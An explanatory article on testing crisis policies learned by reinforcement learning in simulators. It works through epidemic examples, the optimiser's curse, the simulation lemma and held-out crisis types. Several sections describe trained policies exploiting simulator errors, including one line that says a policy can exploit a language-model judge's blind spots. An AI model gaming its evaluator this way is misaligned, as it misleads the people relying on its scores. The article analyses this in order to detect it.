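# Testing crisis policies learned in simulation: overfitting to the simulator and generalisation to unseen crises

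## How a crisis policy is learned and scored in a simulator

A crisis policy is a rule that maps what officials observe during an emergency to an action. For example, a health ministry might close schools whenever hospital admissions pass a set number, or a control program might open a floodgate when a river gauge reaches a set height. The actions a policy chooses among, such as closing schools, guaranteeing bank deposits or cutting power to a district, are called interventions. People can write these rules by hand, or a computer can find them by trial and error using reinforcement learning. The trials mostly take place in a simulator, which is any model that takes a situation and an action and produces the next situation. A scenario is one simulated crisis, with its starting state, parameters and random events.

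Interest in the method grew during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bolshov and Chumachenko (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, reviewed 13 peer-reviewed studies in which a learned policy chooses restrictions. In most of them, the policy picks from a short list of restriction levels, and 11 of the 13 weigh the severity of the epidemic against social or economic harm. A toy version with the same parts can be worked by hand.

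### A town of 100,000 people

Everyone in the town is susceptible (S), infected (I) or recovered (R). Once a week the council picks a level of restriction, a, which is none, partial or lockdown. Three equations then give the next week:

S(t+1) = S(t) − β(a) · S(t) · I(t) / N

I(t+1) = I(t) + β(a) · S(t) · I(t) / N − γ · I(t)

R(t+1) = R(t) + γ · I(t)

N is the population. The infection rate β(a) is the number of people one infected person would infect in a week if everyone else were susceptible: 1.5 with no restrictions, 0.9 with partial ones, 0.3 in a lockdown. The share of infected people who recover each week, γ, is 0.6. After each week the council's choice earns a reward:

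r(t) = −0.02 · I(t+1) − c(a)

The first term is hospital load, assuming that 2% of infected people need a bed. The second is economic cost, converted into hospital bed-weeks: 0 for no restrictions, 10 for partial restrictions and 30 for a lockdown. These figures are invented, but the structure is published. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (Wan, Zhang and Song, 2020) uses the same three groups, lets the intervention level set the infection rate, and adds new infections to a weighted intervention cost.

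Suppose the policy imposes nothing below 1,500 infected people, partial restrictions from 1,500 and a lockdown from 2,000. The epidemic begins with 1,000 people infected and nobody recovered. The policy therefore imposes nothing in week 1, and the equations give 1.5 × 99,000 × 1,000 / 100,000 = 1,485 new infections. Since 600 people recover, the week ends with 1,885 infected, so the policy brings in partial restrictions.

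| Week | Infected at start | Level chosen | New infections | Recoveries | Infected at end | Hospital beds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | none | 1,485 | 600 | 1,885 | 37.7 | −37.7 |
| 2 | 1,885 | partial | 1,654 | 1,131 | 2,408 | 48.2 | −58.2 |
| 3 | 2,408 | lockdown | 692 | 1,445 | 1,655 | 33.1 | −63.1 |

The return is the total reward over the scenario, here −159. With both thresholds halved, the council instead locks down at once, lifts all restrictions in week 2, when infections have dropped to 697, and locks down again in week 3. That rule has a return of −118 and leaves 908 people infected. Never restricting anything has a return of −236 and leaves 6,394 infected.

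The ranking depends on the penalties in the reward formula. If the penalty for restrictions is four times as large, never restricting still returns −236, which is now the best of the three; the original thresholds return −279 and the halved ones −298. Chen and Zilka (2025), *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, found a similar effect with a fully trained policy. When they set the objective to economic welfare, the interventions disappeared, and infections and deaths rose several times over. A return is therefore hard to interpret without the reward formula. The length of the scenario matters too, because a three-week total leaves out later outcomes for people still infected on the last day. Researchers either sum rewards over a longer fixed period or sum them with no fixed end and discount later ones.

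### The reinforcement learning loop

Comparing two sets of thresholds and keeping the better one is a crude form of learning. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) does this systematically for one of its two policies. It simulates 100 days under each combination in a grid of intensive-care occupancy thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest cost.

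Their other policy comes from Q-learning, a standard algorithm that needs no thresholds. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pairing of a situation s and an action a, and the entry is an estimate of the return that follows. The algorithm reads the current situation, picks an action, receives a reward r and a new situation s′ from the simulator, and corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + δ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

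α is the step size, δ is the discount on the future, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new situation. In the town example, if every entry starts at zero and α is 0.1, the first week moves the entry for "1,000 infected, no restrictions" from 0 to −3.8. On later passes, the maximum term adds the penalties from the following weeks, so the entry reflects the outbreak as well as the first week's small penalty. The finished policy picks the action with the highest entry in each situation. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network.

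Training includes some random choices because an algorithm that always took the action that currently looked best would never learn how well the others work. In *Exploring optimal control of epidemic spread using reinforcement learning*, Ohi, Mridha and colleagues (2020) began training with entirely random movement restrictions and lowered the share of random choices towards 10% over 7,000 simulated epidemics.

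The simulator generates every new situation and reward in this loop. If an error in the simulator makes an action look better than it is, the algorithm will tend to settle on that action, which is one reason a score from the same simulator can be too high.

### What stands in for the world

The town is an example of the oldest kind of simulator, which people build from explicit rules. The rules can be equations for whole groups, as they are here, or they can govern individuals who move about and meet. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation policies* (Kompella et al., 2020) uses an open-source simulator of the second type, in which individuals interact at specific places in a community. Of the 13 studies in Bolshov and Chumachenko's review, six use equations for groups, six simulate interacting individuals and one combines the two. Equations take little computing and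 are easy to inspect, but the simple ones treat everyone in a group as equally likely to catch the disease. Models of individuals can represent a crowded school or a single superspreader, but they need much more computing.

A world model is a simulator learned from data. In its pure form, it is a neural network trained on past records to predict the next situation from the current one and the action taken, with no hand-written equations. In their work on COVID-19 in China, Wan and colleagues learn only part of the simulator from data. They keep the epidemic equations but re-estimate the infection and removal rates from case data at each decision point. Early in a pandemic those data are noisy, scarce and drawn from a single episode, so they pool data from several similar regions. A world model with no built-in equations would depend even more on these limited records, which cannot show what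 a lockdown does in a place that never had one.

The newest family of simulators uses language models, which can play the public, the press or the course of events. They suit crises where the action is a statement and the outcome is how people react to it. In Lin, Ran and colleagues (2026), *Crisis-Bench*, one language model manages a company's public relations through a seven-day scandal, another chooses the next event from a prepared pool, and a third scores each response as the public might. A formula converts the scores into a share price. *BrandEval* (2026), a benchmark in the same area, describes a wider body of work in which language models simulate markets and social networks, but finds that these simulations rarely stress-test crisis communication when competitors respond.

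### Why so much rests on simulation

Chen and Zilka call learning by direct trial and error on a population "neither feasible nor ethical". Nobody can release a virus in forty towns and lock down half of them to compare the results. The same is true of starting a bank run or blacking out a region to see which response works best. Even a government that followed a learned policy through a real epidemic would see only one course of events, not what would have happened had it acted differently.

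A real epidemic also provides too few trials for this kind of learning. Iannucci and colleagues let their policies choose an intervention every 10 days over 300 days of England's epidemic, for 30 decisions in total. They tried an ordinary Q-learner that updated its table once per decision, as it would have to in real life. The table had 800 entries (200 bands of intensive-care occupancy and four actions), so most were hardly ever updated, and intensive-care load exceeded England's recorded peak. The version that worked ran 80,000 simulated episodes for each of 25 parameter draws at every decision. This comparison was itself a simulation, but a real epidemic would offer no more decisions to learn from.

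An algorithm can also learn a crisis policy directly from records of past crises, without a simulator. Chen and Zilka object that such methods struggle when the learned policy moves beyond the situations and actions that the records cover. A simulator can still produce results for those cases, but they may not be reliable. For now, simulated results are often the only evidence available. Kompella and colleagues, for example, state that no real community has put their policies into practice.

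### One model, three jobs

A study of a learned policy needs a way to generate scenarios, supply the experience the policy learns from, and produce the final score. One model often does all three of these separate jobs, though a paper's description of its "environment" may not make that obvious.

Iannucci and colleagues set out each step clearly. Their simulator extends the town's three groups to 14, including groups for vaccination and intensive care, and the policies learn from runs of this simulator. When a learned policy departs from what the British government did, the real hospital counts no longer apply, so a version of the same model, fitted to the whole series of real counts, generates the counts that would have followed. Iannucci and colleagues compare these generated counts with the government's record and conclude that both policies substantially reduce the intensive-care burden.

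As a safeguard, the policy is not given the true infection rates and has to estimate them as counts arrive. But after the first decision, the counts come from the same equations that the policy uses to plan. In those equations, the official level of restriction is the only aspect of behaviour that affects the infection rate. If people also chose to stay at home as hospital wards filled, the training runs, the generated counts and the final score would all leave out this effect, so the comparison would not reveal the error.

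An in-model score comes from the simulator used to optimise the policy. An off-model score comes from running the same policy, without retraining, in another simulator or in reality. For the town, the other simulator might be a model of individual residents built by a different team. The jobs can also be split in other ways, such as by taking the starting conditions from historical outbreaks and using the simulator only for training.

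### New seeds, faster viruses and bank runs

A policy's score depends on the scenarios the simulator runs, as well as on the simulator itself. Suppose the town's developer trains on epidemics whose unrestricted infection rate is between 1.2 and 1.8, and chance decides the exact number of infections each week. Wan and colleagues add chance in this way, using a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of events. A random seed is the number that determines the outcomes of the chance events.

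A test on a new seed with the same range of viruses is in-distribution because the new scenario comes from the same source as the training scenarios. In week 1 of the worked example, a new seed would typically shift the 1,485 infections by about 39 either way. Although this is a mild test, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that policies trained and tested on one fixed environment often fail on unseen seeds.

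A virus that spreads 50% faster, with an unrestricted rate of 2.25, is out-of-distribution (OOD) because it lies outside the range the developer trained on. If the training range had run from 1 to 3, the same virus would have been in-distribution. Because the label depends on the training range, readers can't check a claim of OOD success unless the developer publishes that range.

The generalisation gap is the standard measure of what a policy loses between training and testing. Kirk and colleagues define it as the expected return on the training scenarios minus the expected return on the test scenarios. Here the training set is the single worked scenario, and the test scenario is the faster virus, with all three infection rates up by half. The original thresholds return −159 in training and −193 in testing, a gap of 34. The halved thresholds return −118 and −141, a gap of 23. Part of each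 gap reflects the worse epidemic, which would lower the return of almost any rule, so interpreting the gap requires running a comparison policy on the same scenarios. If the test scenarios are the same as the training scenarios, the gap is zero for any policy.

A bank run is a different crisis type, meaning a class of scenarios with its own causal mechanism. Depositors withdraw money because they expect others to, and the useful actions are guarantees and emergency loans. The town's policy cannot be applied to a bank run because its input is a count of infected people and its output is a level of restriction. Kirk and colleagues likewise assume that the available actions are the same in every environment. A test across crisis types therefore needs a common format, such as written situation reports as input and written decisions as output.

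Scenarios are held-out if the developer kept them away from training, tuning and selection, and used them only for the final test. A fresh seed can be both held-out and in-distribution. The faster virus is out-of-distribution for a policy trained on the slower range, but it stops being held-out if the developer tries ten pairs of thresholds on it and publishes the pair that scored best. How much the held-out crises should differ from the training ones, whether by seed, virus or crisis type, depends on the claim the developer wants to make.

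## Why a policy scores too well in the simulator that trained it

A policy's score in the simulator that trained it can overstate how good the policy is for three reasons, each of which leaves a different pattern in the results. The policy may have memorised the scenarios it trained on. The developer or the learning algorithm may have selected it because the simulator's errors happened to favour it. Or the policy may have learned actions that steer the simulated crisis into situations where the simulator's errors raise its score.

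| Cause | Fresh scenarios in the same simulator | Another simulator, or reality | The overstatement grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising scenarios | Score drops | Score drops | Fewer training scenarios |
| Selecting on model error | Score holds | Score drops | More candidate policies |
| Steering into model error | Score holds | Score drops, and can keep dropping as training continues | Longer training, and distance from the data behind the simulator |

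A test on new random seeds therefore catches memorising and misses both kinds of model error. Most projects probably have some of each.

### Memorising a finite set of scenarios

Suppose the town from the worked example is equally likely to face a slow virus or a fast one, and the council can choose between two rules. The strict rule scores −120 with either virus. The lax rule scores −80 with the slow virus and −160 with the fast one, so it also averages −120. The developer tries both rules on one simulated virus and keeps the one that scores better, which is the lax rule (−80) if the virus is slow and the strict rule (−120) if it is fast. The better score therefore averages −100, although each rule averages only −120.

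The extra 20 points come from fitting the choice to the one virus the developer happened to draw. The excess falls to 10 points with two training viruses, about 5 with ten, and less than 2 with a hundred. A neural network can fit the training set much more closely than a choice between two rules can. For example, if all its training epidemics peak in week 6, it can learn to lock down in week 5 regardless of the case count.

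Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this excess the simulation optimisation bias. They took the underlying mathematics from optimisation research of the 1990s, which they say had not yet reached reinforcement learning or robotics. Each of their scenarios is a version of a physics simulator with its own randomly drawn masses, friction and delays. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π over all possible draws, and let Ĵ(π) be its average return over the n draws used for training. The bias is

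b = E[ max Ĵ(π) ] − max J(π)

Both maxima run over all the policies the algorithm could choose, and E is the average over all the training sets it could have drawn. The proof that b is never negative takes three steps:

1. In any training set, the best score is at least as high as the score of any particular policy π, so max Ĵ ≥ Ĵ(π).
2. Averaging over training sets keeps the inequality. Because the draws are random, Ĵ(π) averages out to J(π), which gives E[max Ĵ] ≥ J(π).
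3. This is true of every policy, including the one that is really best. Therefore E[max Ĵ] ≥ max J.

The bias b follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function, such as the maximum, is at least as large as the function of the average. The bias is zero only if the truly best policy scores highest on every possible training set. A published score can overstate the winning policy's performance by more than b, because that policy may be worse than the best one available.

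Muratore and colleagues also show that adding draws cannot increase the bias on average. An average over n + 1 draws equals the average of n + 1 smaller averages, each leaving out one draw. A single policy used for all of those smaller sets cannot beat a separate policy tailored to each.

Nobody can calculate b directly without knowing the best achievable score, so the algorithm compares policies instead. It trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then trains several reference policies, each on a fresh set. It measures how much better each reference policy does on its own set than the candidate does there. If the gap is large, the candidate has fitted its training set too closely, and the algorithm starts again with more simulators. Most of the simulated experience therefore goes into training policies that nobody will use.

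Policies trained in simulation were tested on two real machines, one that keeps a ball in the centre of a plate and one that keeps a pole upright on a cart. Policies trained on a single version of the simulator had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but 2 of the trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Most of the policies trained on randomised versions worked on the real machines without further training. The difference was large, though the samples were small (40 runs per policy for the ball and 10 for the pole).

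These machines are a favourable case because their equations are well known and the parameters are the main uncertainty. The method assumes that the real system is another draw from the range used in training. For the town, a developer could simulate thousands of infection rates and still leave people's voluntary caution out of every simulation.

### Selecting on model error

Jensen's inequality also applies when the errors are in the simulator itself. Decision analysts call the result the optimiser's curse, a name that seems to come from Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* (2006), according to a 2026 blog post with the same title. Smith and Winkler showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to come top if its error was positive.

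For crisis policies, suppose a developer has 100 candidates that would all score exactly 50 in reality. The simulator gives each one a score of 50 plus an error. The errors are independent, average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winner scores about 50 + 10 × 2.51 = 75 in the simulator. It would still score 50 in reality. The excess rises quickly with the first few candidates and slowly after that:

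| Candidate policies | Winner's average score in the simulator | Winner's score in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 50 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 50 |

The row for three candidates matches Smith and Winkler's example, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes. In it, three options are all worth zero, the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and the expected disappointment is 0.85.

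Running more episodes of each policy reduces the chance variation in its average score but doesn't change the simulator's error for that policy. If the score of a single episode varies by chance with a standard deviation of 20, averaging m episodes reduces the standard deviation to 20/√m.

| Episodes per policy | Chance variation in each average | Winner's average score in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
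| 4 | 10 | 85.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 75.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 75.1 |

The extra episodes remove the part of the excess that came from lucky episodes, and the score settles at 75. This is still 25 points too high, even though the 95% confidence interval at 10,000 episodes extends less than half a point either side of the winner's score. The interval measures only the uncertainty from sampling episodes. The remaining error comes from the simulator itself, so 10,000 fresh episodes would give about the same score.

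The example assumes that the policies are equally good and their errors are independent, and both assumptions make the effect larger. If one policy is clearly better than the others, it will usually score highest because it is better. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that the expected disappointment with three options falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for those cases because of a simulation mistake, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly than first reported. Similar policies also tend to share the simulator's errors. If the errors of any two of the 100 policies have a correlation of 0.75, the excess halves to about 12.5 points. However, a learning algorithm may effectively compare far more than 100 policies during training, which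 would increase the excess.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull each score towards what was plausible beforehand. Suppose the 100 policies do differ, with true values spread around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the same as the simulator's errors. The winner now scores about 85.5 on average. Half of the variance in scores comes from real differences and half from error, so the adjustment keeps half of the winner's lead over 50. The adjusted score is 67.7, which matches the winner's average true value.

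The adjustment is only as accurate as the estimate of the simulator's error. The developer has to get that estimate from real outcomes or a second simulator, because running the same simulator again cannot provide it. A second simulator helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's.

### How far off a score can be

The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's return in a simulator can be from its return in reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh published in 2002. Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give it in this form, with δ again as the discount on future rewards:

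| J_sim(π) − J_real(π) | ≤ ε_R / (1 − δ) + δ · ε_P · R_max / (1 − δ)²

R_max is the largest reward available in one step. ε_R is the simulator's largest error in any reward. ε_P is its largest error in predicting the next situation, measured in total variation, which is the biggest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and its true probability. If ε_P is 0.01 and the true chance that a hospital fills up next week is 5%, the simulator's figure must be between 4% and 6%.

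With a discount of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If the simulator's rewards are exact and its transition error is 0.01, it puts at most 1% of the probability on the wrong situation at each step. Landing in the wrong situation can change the return from the next step onward by at most 20, discounted by one step, so each step adds at most 0.01 × 20 × 0.95 = 0.19 to the error in the score. Summing over the discounted steps multiplies this by 20, so the score could be off by as much as 3.8, or 19% of the range, even though the simulator's predictions are right to within one percentage point.

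The standard bound is often loose. As Lobel and Parr explain, the calculation lets the simulator misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step without ever running out. Over a long scenario, that adds up to more than all the probability there is. They keep track of how much is left and obtain a tighter limit, which for these numbers is 3.2. The difference is much larger with bigger errors or more patient discounting:

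| Discount | Transition error | Highest possible return | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 20 | 38 | 13.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

In the second row, the standard bound exceeds the whole scale, so it rules nothing out. Lobel and Parr's version cannot be improved without further assumptions, because they construct a case that reaches it. In that case, a good situation lasts forever in one model, while the other has a small chance at each step of falling into a situation that gives no reward and has no exit. An example would be an electricity grid that never fails in the simulator but in reality has a 1% chance each week of permanent collapse. With weekly steps and a discount of 0.95, its simulated return would be 20 and its real return 16.8.

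Most simulators are not wrong in such an unlucky way, which is another reason the bound tends to overstate the problem. In a typical crisis model, some errors cancel out, and a misplaced probability makes a week slightly worse rather than causing a permanent disaster.

In practice, the larger difficulty is finding a value for ε_P. The lemma requires the largest error over every situation and action, including combinations that have never occurred. Developers can measure only the average error on recorded data, and the bound is not guaranteed to hold if they use that average instead. The lemma also assumes that the simulator and the real world have the same set of situations. If the infection rate depends on public trust and the simulator has no variable for trust, there is no transition error to measure. Mahajan and Zhang extend the bound to cases where the policy sees different observations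 in reality than it saw in the simulator, which would cover late or incomplete case counts, but their version requires estimating another worst-case error.

The lemma does not give the direction of the error. A policy that someone wrote before seeing the simulator might score too high or too low. Optimisation favours policies whose scores are too high, so a trained policy's error is more likely to be near the upper limit. The best policy in the simulator can also do worse in reality than the best real-world policy. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the bound, or 6.4 points in the example.

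### Steering into the simulator's mistakes

In the 100-policy example, the simulator's error for each policy was fixed before anyone chose the policy with the best score. In a crisis, a policy's actions determine which situations come next, so training can also move the policy towards situations where the simulator most overestimates its performance. Reinforcement learning researchers call this simulator exploitation, or model exploitation when the simulator is learned.

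In the town example, the rule with halved thresholds locks down twice, and in the simulator the second lockdown works as well as the first. If residents were in fact tired of the second lockdown, and the infection rate fell only to 0.9 instead of 0.3, the rule would return −134 instead of −118 and leave 1,676 people infected instead of 908. The original thresholds lead to only one lockdown in the three weeks, so their return would stay at −159. The halved thresholds would still be better, but more than a third of their advantage in the simulator would have come from overestimating the effect of the second lockdown.

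An algorithm that trains on year-long epidemics has many more chances to exploit this error. It could learn to switch lockdowns on and off every week because each new lockdown works perfectly in the simulator and has little downside. A policy can similarly exploit any blind spots in a language model that acts as a judge.

A policy's exploitation of simulator errors is hard to notice from inside that simulator, because the return rises during training as it should and the improvement holds on fresh seeds. A developer can check for it by saving copies of the policy at intervals and scoring each copy in a second simulator. If the score keeps rising in the training simulator but falls in the second, the later training is probably exploiting errors. Another sign is that the policy spends its time in situations unlike any in the data used to build the simulator.

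### A measured case: a robot that learned to walk in a neural network

Singh (2026) measured steering in detail in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, completed in November 2026. The audit examined the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot called ANYmal D will move next, given its recent movements and motor commands. Policies learn to walk by trial and error on these predictions, without using the robot.

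Singh, an independent researcher, rebuilt the network and checked that it matched the released code exactly. Singh trained the rebuilt simulators on data from the one recording the original developers had released, which has ten 20-second episodes. The simulators were accurate on parts of the recording kept out of training. Singh then trained one policy in each of three simulators and tested each policy for 80 episodes in a separate physics model of the robot. All three policies fell in every episode, whereas at most 0.2% of their episodes inside the simulators had ended in a fall.

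For comparison, Singh also trained a policy in the simulator that the developers had released, which had learned from far more data.

| | Policies from the three rebuilt simulators | Policy from the released simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Return inside its own simulator | 3.79 to 5.13 | 2.07 |
| Episodes with a fall in the physics model | 100% | 10% |
| Distance from the training data, compared with the developers' own policy | 6.6 to 7.9 times as far | 1.9 times as far |

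The policies with the highest in-model scores could not walk. The returns are not quite comparable, because the training method subtracts a penalty when the released simulator's five predictors disagree, while the three rebuilt simulators had no penalty. That may account for some of the difference in return, but the difference in falls does not depend on it.

Singh first traces the problem to the recording, which contains 10,000 moments of walking and no falls, so the part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had no falls to learn from. When Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true movements of a robot that was about to fall, they predicted the fall in 12% of cases at best. In these simulators, a policy could stumble in a way that would bring down a real robot and still collect rewards.

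The recording also covered few kinds of walking, and only 12.8% of the speeds and turns that the policies practised were close to any in it. During training, the policies moved towards movements unlike those in the recording, and nothing in the simulator penalised them for it. This distance from the data seems to matter as well as the missing falls. The released simulator also failed to predict its own policy's falls (it missed all eight that Singh checked), but that policy stayed much closer to familiar movements and fell far less often.

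Singh tried two ways to repair the simulator, and neither worked. The first was to rebuild it with five predictors and the penalty for disagreement among them. One policy trained in it stood still, and another fell in every episode. The second was to train new simulators on 6 million moments of movement generated in the physics model, many of them from bad policies and random motion. One of these predicted the physics more accurately than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead, but the developers' own policy fell in 39% of episodes in it and in none in the released simulator. A policy that learned in a version with less training ended each episode at once, because the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking. Singh attributes part of this failure to two mistakes in the design of the new simulators, so it is weak evidence of what better data could achieve.

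The last experiment had fewer confounding factors. Singh made 18 slightly modified copies of the released simulator by briefly training each on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted movement better than the original at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. A developer who chose the simulator with the lowest short-range error would have chosen one of those 13. How well a trusted policy walked inside each copy was a better guide, although this may only measure how much the copy differed from the original.

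The study covers one robot and one style of walking, and the falls in its final test were simulated in a physics model that Singh built by hand. Staying upright there was possible, since the developers' own policy fell in only 1 of its 80 episodes. No other group has reproduced the results.

### Crises without recorded collapses

Singh did not test anything like an epidemic or a bank run, so applying the result to crises is an inference. The main reason to expect the same problem is that crisis records also contain few of the worst outcomes, since officials usually step in before a total collapse. A world model would be trained on many weeks of strained hospitals and almost none in which hospitals stopped working. It could then predict that a town can safely strain its hospitals more than any town ever has.

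Training in that model would tend to push a policy there. The reward formula penalises interventions, so the policy with the smallest penalty is usually one that waits as long as it can. In the robot's case, optimising for faster rewards moved the policies away from the data. For a crisis policy, optimisation would reduce the intervention penalty, and the largest reductions may come from waiting until close to the point of collapse.

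Simulators built from equations have some protection, because their rules still apply outside the range of past data. More infections always mean more hospital patients, for example. But these simulators only include a collapse if someone writes it into the rules. The town's formula applies the same penalty for every patient, however many there are, because the model has no limit on beds. Earlier, when the penalty for restrictions was four times as large, never restricting was the best of the three rules, with a return of −236. Suppose the town has 50 beds, and the penalty for a patient who cannot get one is ten times that for a patient who can. Never restricting would then return about −1,120. The other two rules never fill the beds, so their returns would stay at −279 and −298.

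Developers can adapt two of Singh's checks to a crisis simulator before they trust a score from it. First, they can count how often the worst outcome occurs in simulated runs, including runs under a deliberately reckless policy. If hospitals never fail even under that policy, the simulator probably cannot represent hospital failure. Second, they can compare the situations the policy reaches with those in the historical records. If the policy spends much of its time in situations outside those records, no data support the rewards it receives there.

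## Choosing which crises to hold out, and how many

A developer can use fresh outbreaks from the same simulator to test whether a policy can handle new outbreaks of a familiar disease. To support a claim that the policy can handle crises in general, the developer has to test it on whole crisis types left out of training. This second test needs many types, because even a thousand simulated bank runs would test the policy on only one kind of crisis.

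Kirk and colleagues provide a framework, zero-shot policy transfer, that covers both tests. The policy trains on one set of scenarios and is then tested on another, with no further training and no data from the new set beforehand. Each scenario has a context, which is the seed, label or list of parameters that stays fixed while the scenario runs and determines everything about it except the available actions. The developer designs a test by choosing which contexts to use for training and which for testing. The policy may still adapt within a scenario, for instance by estimating the infection rate from the first few weeks of cases.

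### Five levels of difference

The test contexts can differ from the training contexts in five main ways, listed here from the weakest test to the strongest.

| What is new in the test | Example for the town's policy | What success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The same range of viruses with new chance events | The policy did more than memorise its training runs | Anything the scenario generator never produces |
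| Parameter value inside the training range | Training on infection rates of 1.2–1.4 and 1.6–1.8, testing at 1.5 | The policy can fill gaps between known cases | More extreme cases |
| Parameter value outside the range | Testing at 2.25 | The policy extends that far in that direction | Larger jumps, and changes in other parameters |
| Combination of familiar values | A fast virus in a town with few hospital beds, after training on each separately | The policy copes when known difficulties interact | Difficulties it has never met |
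| Crisis type | A bank run | Something the policy learned carries over to another mechanism | Types unlike the ones tested |

Success at one level of generalisation is weak evidence of success at the next. A policy that performs well on new random seeds may have learned only how one range of viruses behaves. Even for a single disease, what worked in one wave can fail in another.

New combinations matter because difficulties in a crisis can make each other worse. Suppose the town uses its original thresholds and again has 50 beds, with ten times the usual penalty for each patient without one. With the original virus, at most 48 people need a bed at once, so the limit makes no difference and the return stays at −159. With the virus that spreads 50% faster and no limit on beds, the return is −193. With both the faster virus and the bed limit, 53 people need the 50 beds at the end of the first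 week, and the return falls to −216. Testing the two changes separately would have missed this extra loss.

Kirk and colleagues rank the difficulties slightly differently. They treat unseen combinations of familiar values as easier than values outside the training range. The order probably depends on how strongly the factors interact, so a developer should test both. They rank a new value of a factor with no natural order as the hardest case. Crisis type is such a factor, since bank runs and floods are not points on a scale. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to succeed here. They think success would require prior knowledge, strong built-in assumptions about how scenarios vary, or the ability to adapt during the test. If a developer reports success on a new crisis type, readers should therefore look for one of these three, and if they find none, for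 a leak between training and testing.

It makes sense to start with the weakest test and work up, because a failure is easiest to interpret at the first level where it appears. If a policy fails on new seeds, it may also fail on a bank run because it memorised its training scenarios, rather than because bank runs differ from epidemics. Testing in this order requires a simulator that lets the developer set each parameter separately and records the values used in every scenario.

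The weakest of these tests became common through video games. CoinRun (2019) is a platform game that generates its stages from random seeds, and Procgen (2020) extended the idea to 16 games. In Procgen's standard test, a policy trains on 200 generated stages for 25 million steps and then plays stages from the full range. Kirk and colleagues would make held-out seeds the minimum standard for all reinforcement learning, but they point out that one seed determines everything about a stage, so the test can't show which kind of change made the policy fail. They recommend simulators that generate some details at random and let researchers control the important factors.

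Results from games may also transfer poorly to crises, because crisis types differ mostly in the rules that determine what happens next. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 52 environments for testing generalisation. Of these, 39 vary the starting situation and 19 vary those rules, but only one varies the rules alone.

### New scenarios from the same generator

Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, later applied the same kind of test to the more practical problem of penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own organisation's network to find its weaknesses. They trained one group of policies on four fixed simulated networks, with five, six, seven and eight computers, and another group in a simulator that generated a new network of five to eight computers for every episode. Each group had five training runs of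 a million steps.

| Training networks | Mean reward on the training networks | Mean reward on 100 new networks |
|---|---|---|
| Four fixed networks | 195 ± 5 | Failure |
| A new network every episode | 167 ± 5 | 167 ± 5 |

Simon and colleagues attribute the failure to memorisation. In a fixed network, the same action always reveals the same information, so a policy can memorise what to do after each observation without learning to work out what kind of network it is in. The memorised responses are useless in a new network. A developer who compared only scores on the training networks would have preferred the policies that scored 195.

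The successful policies passed a test at the lowest level, on new networks from the generator they had trained on and in the same range of sizes. The result doesn't show how they would do on a network of 20 computers or on one that changes during the test. New networks from one generator can also share quirks that a policy learns to use. Simon and colleagues compared five training methods and found that four did best on networks with seven computers. They think this is because the generator puts the seventh computer in a highly predictable place. The test networks have the same quirk, so knowledge of the generator raises a policy's score as if it were skill.

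In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) trained attackers and defenders in a simulated computer network and tested them only in simulation. The learned policies held up well on unseen variants of the network, but the defenders did significantly worse when the attacker was also a learned policy. A different attacker is a harder test than a different network layout because it changes how the crisis develops after each defensive action.

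### Defining a type by its mechanism

To hold out a crisis type, the developer first has to decide which crises count as the same type. Everyday labels are a poor guide. Panic buying at petrol stations and a bank run have different labels but the same mechanism, so a policy trained on one has in effect been trained on the other. The label "flood" covers both a river that rises after a week of rain and a dam that collapses in minutes, which call for different actions.

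A better method is to write down four things for each candidate type:

- the quantity that grows or runs out
- what makes it do so
- what the interventions act on
- how long they take to work.

Two crises belong to the same type if their descriptions match after the variables are renamed. For example, the town's epidemic equations could equally describe a rumour. Susceptible people have not heard it, infected people repeat it, and recovered people have lost interest. A developer who trains on epidemics and holds out rumours is testing the policy on the equations it was trained on. The quickest way to check is to see whether the same function in the code generates both crises.

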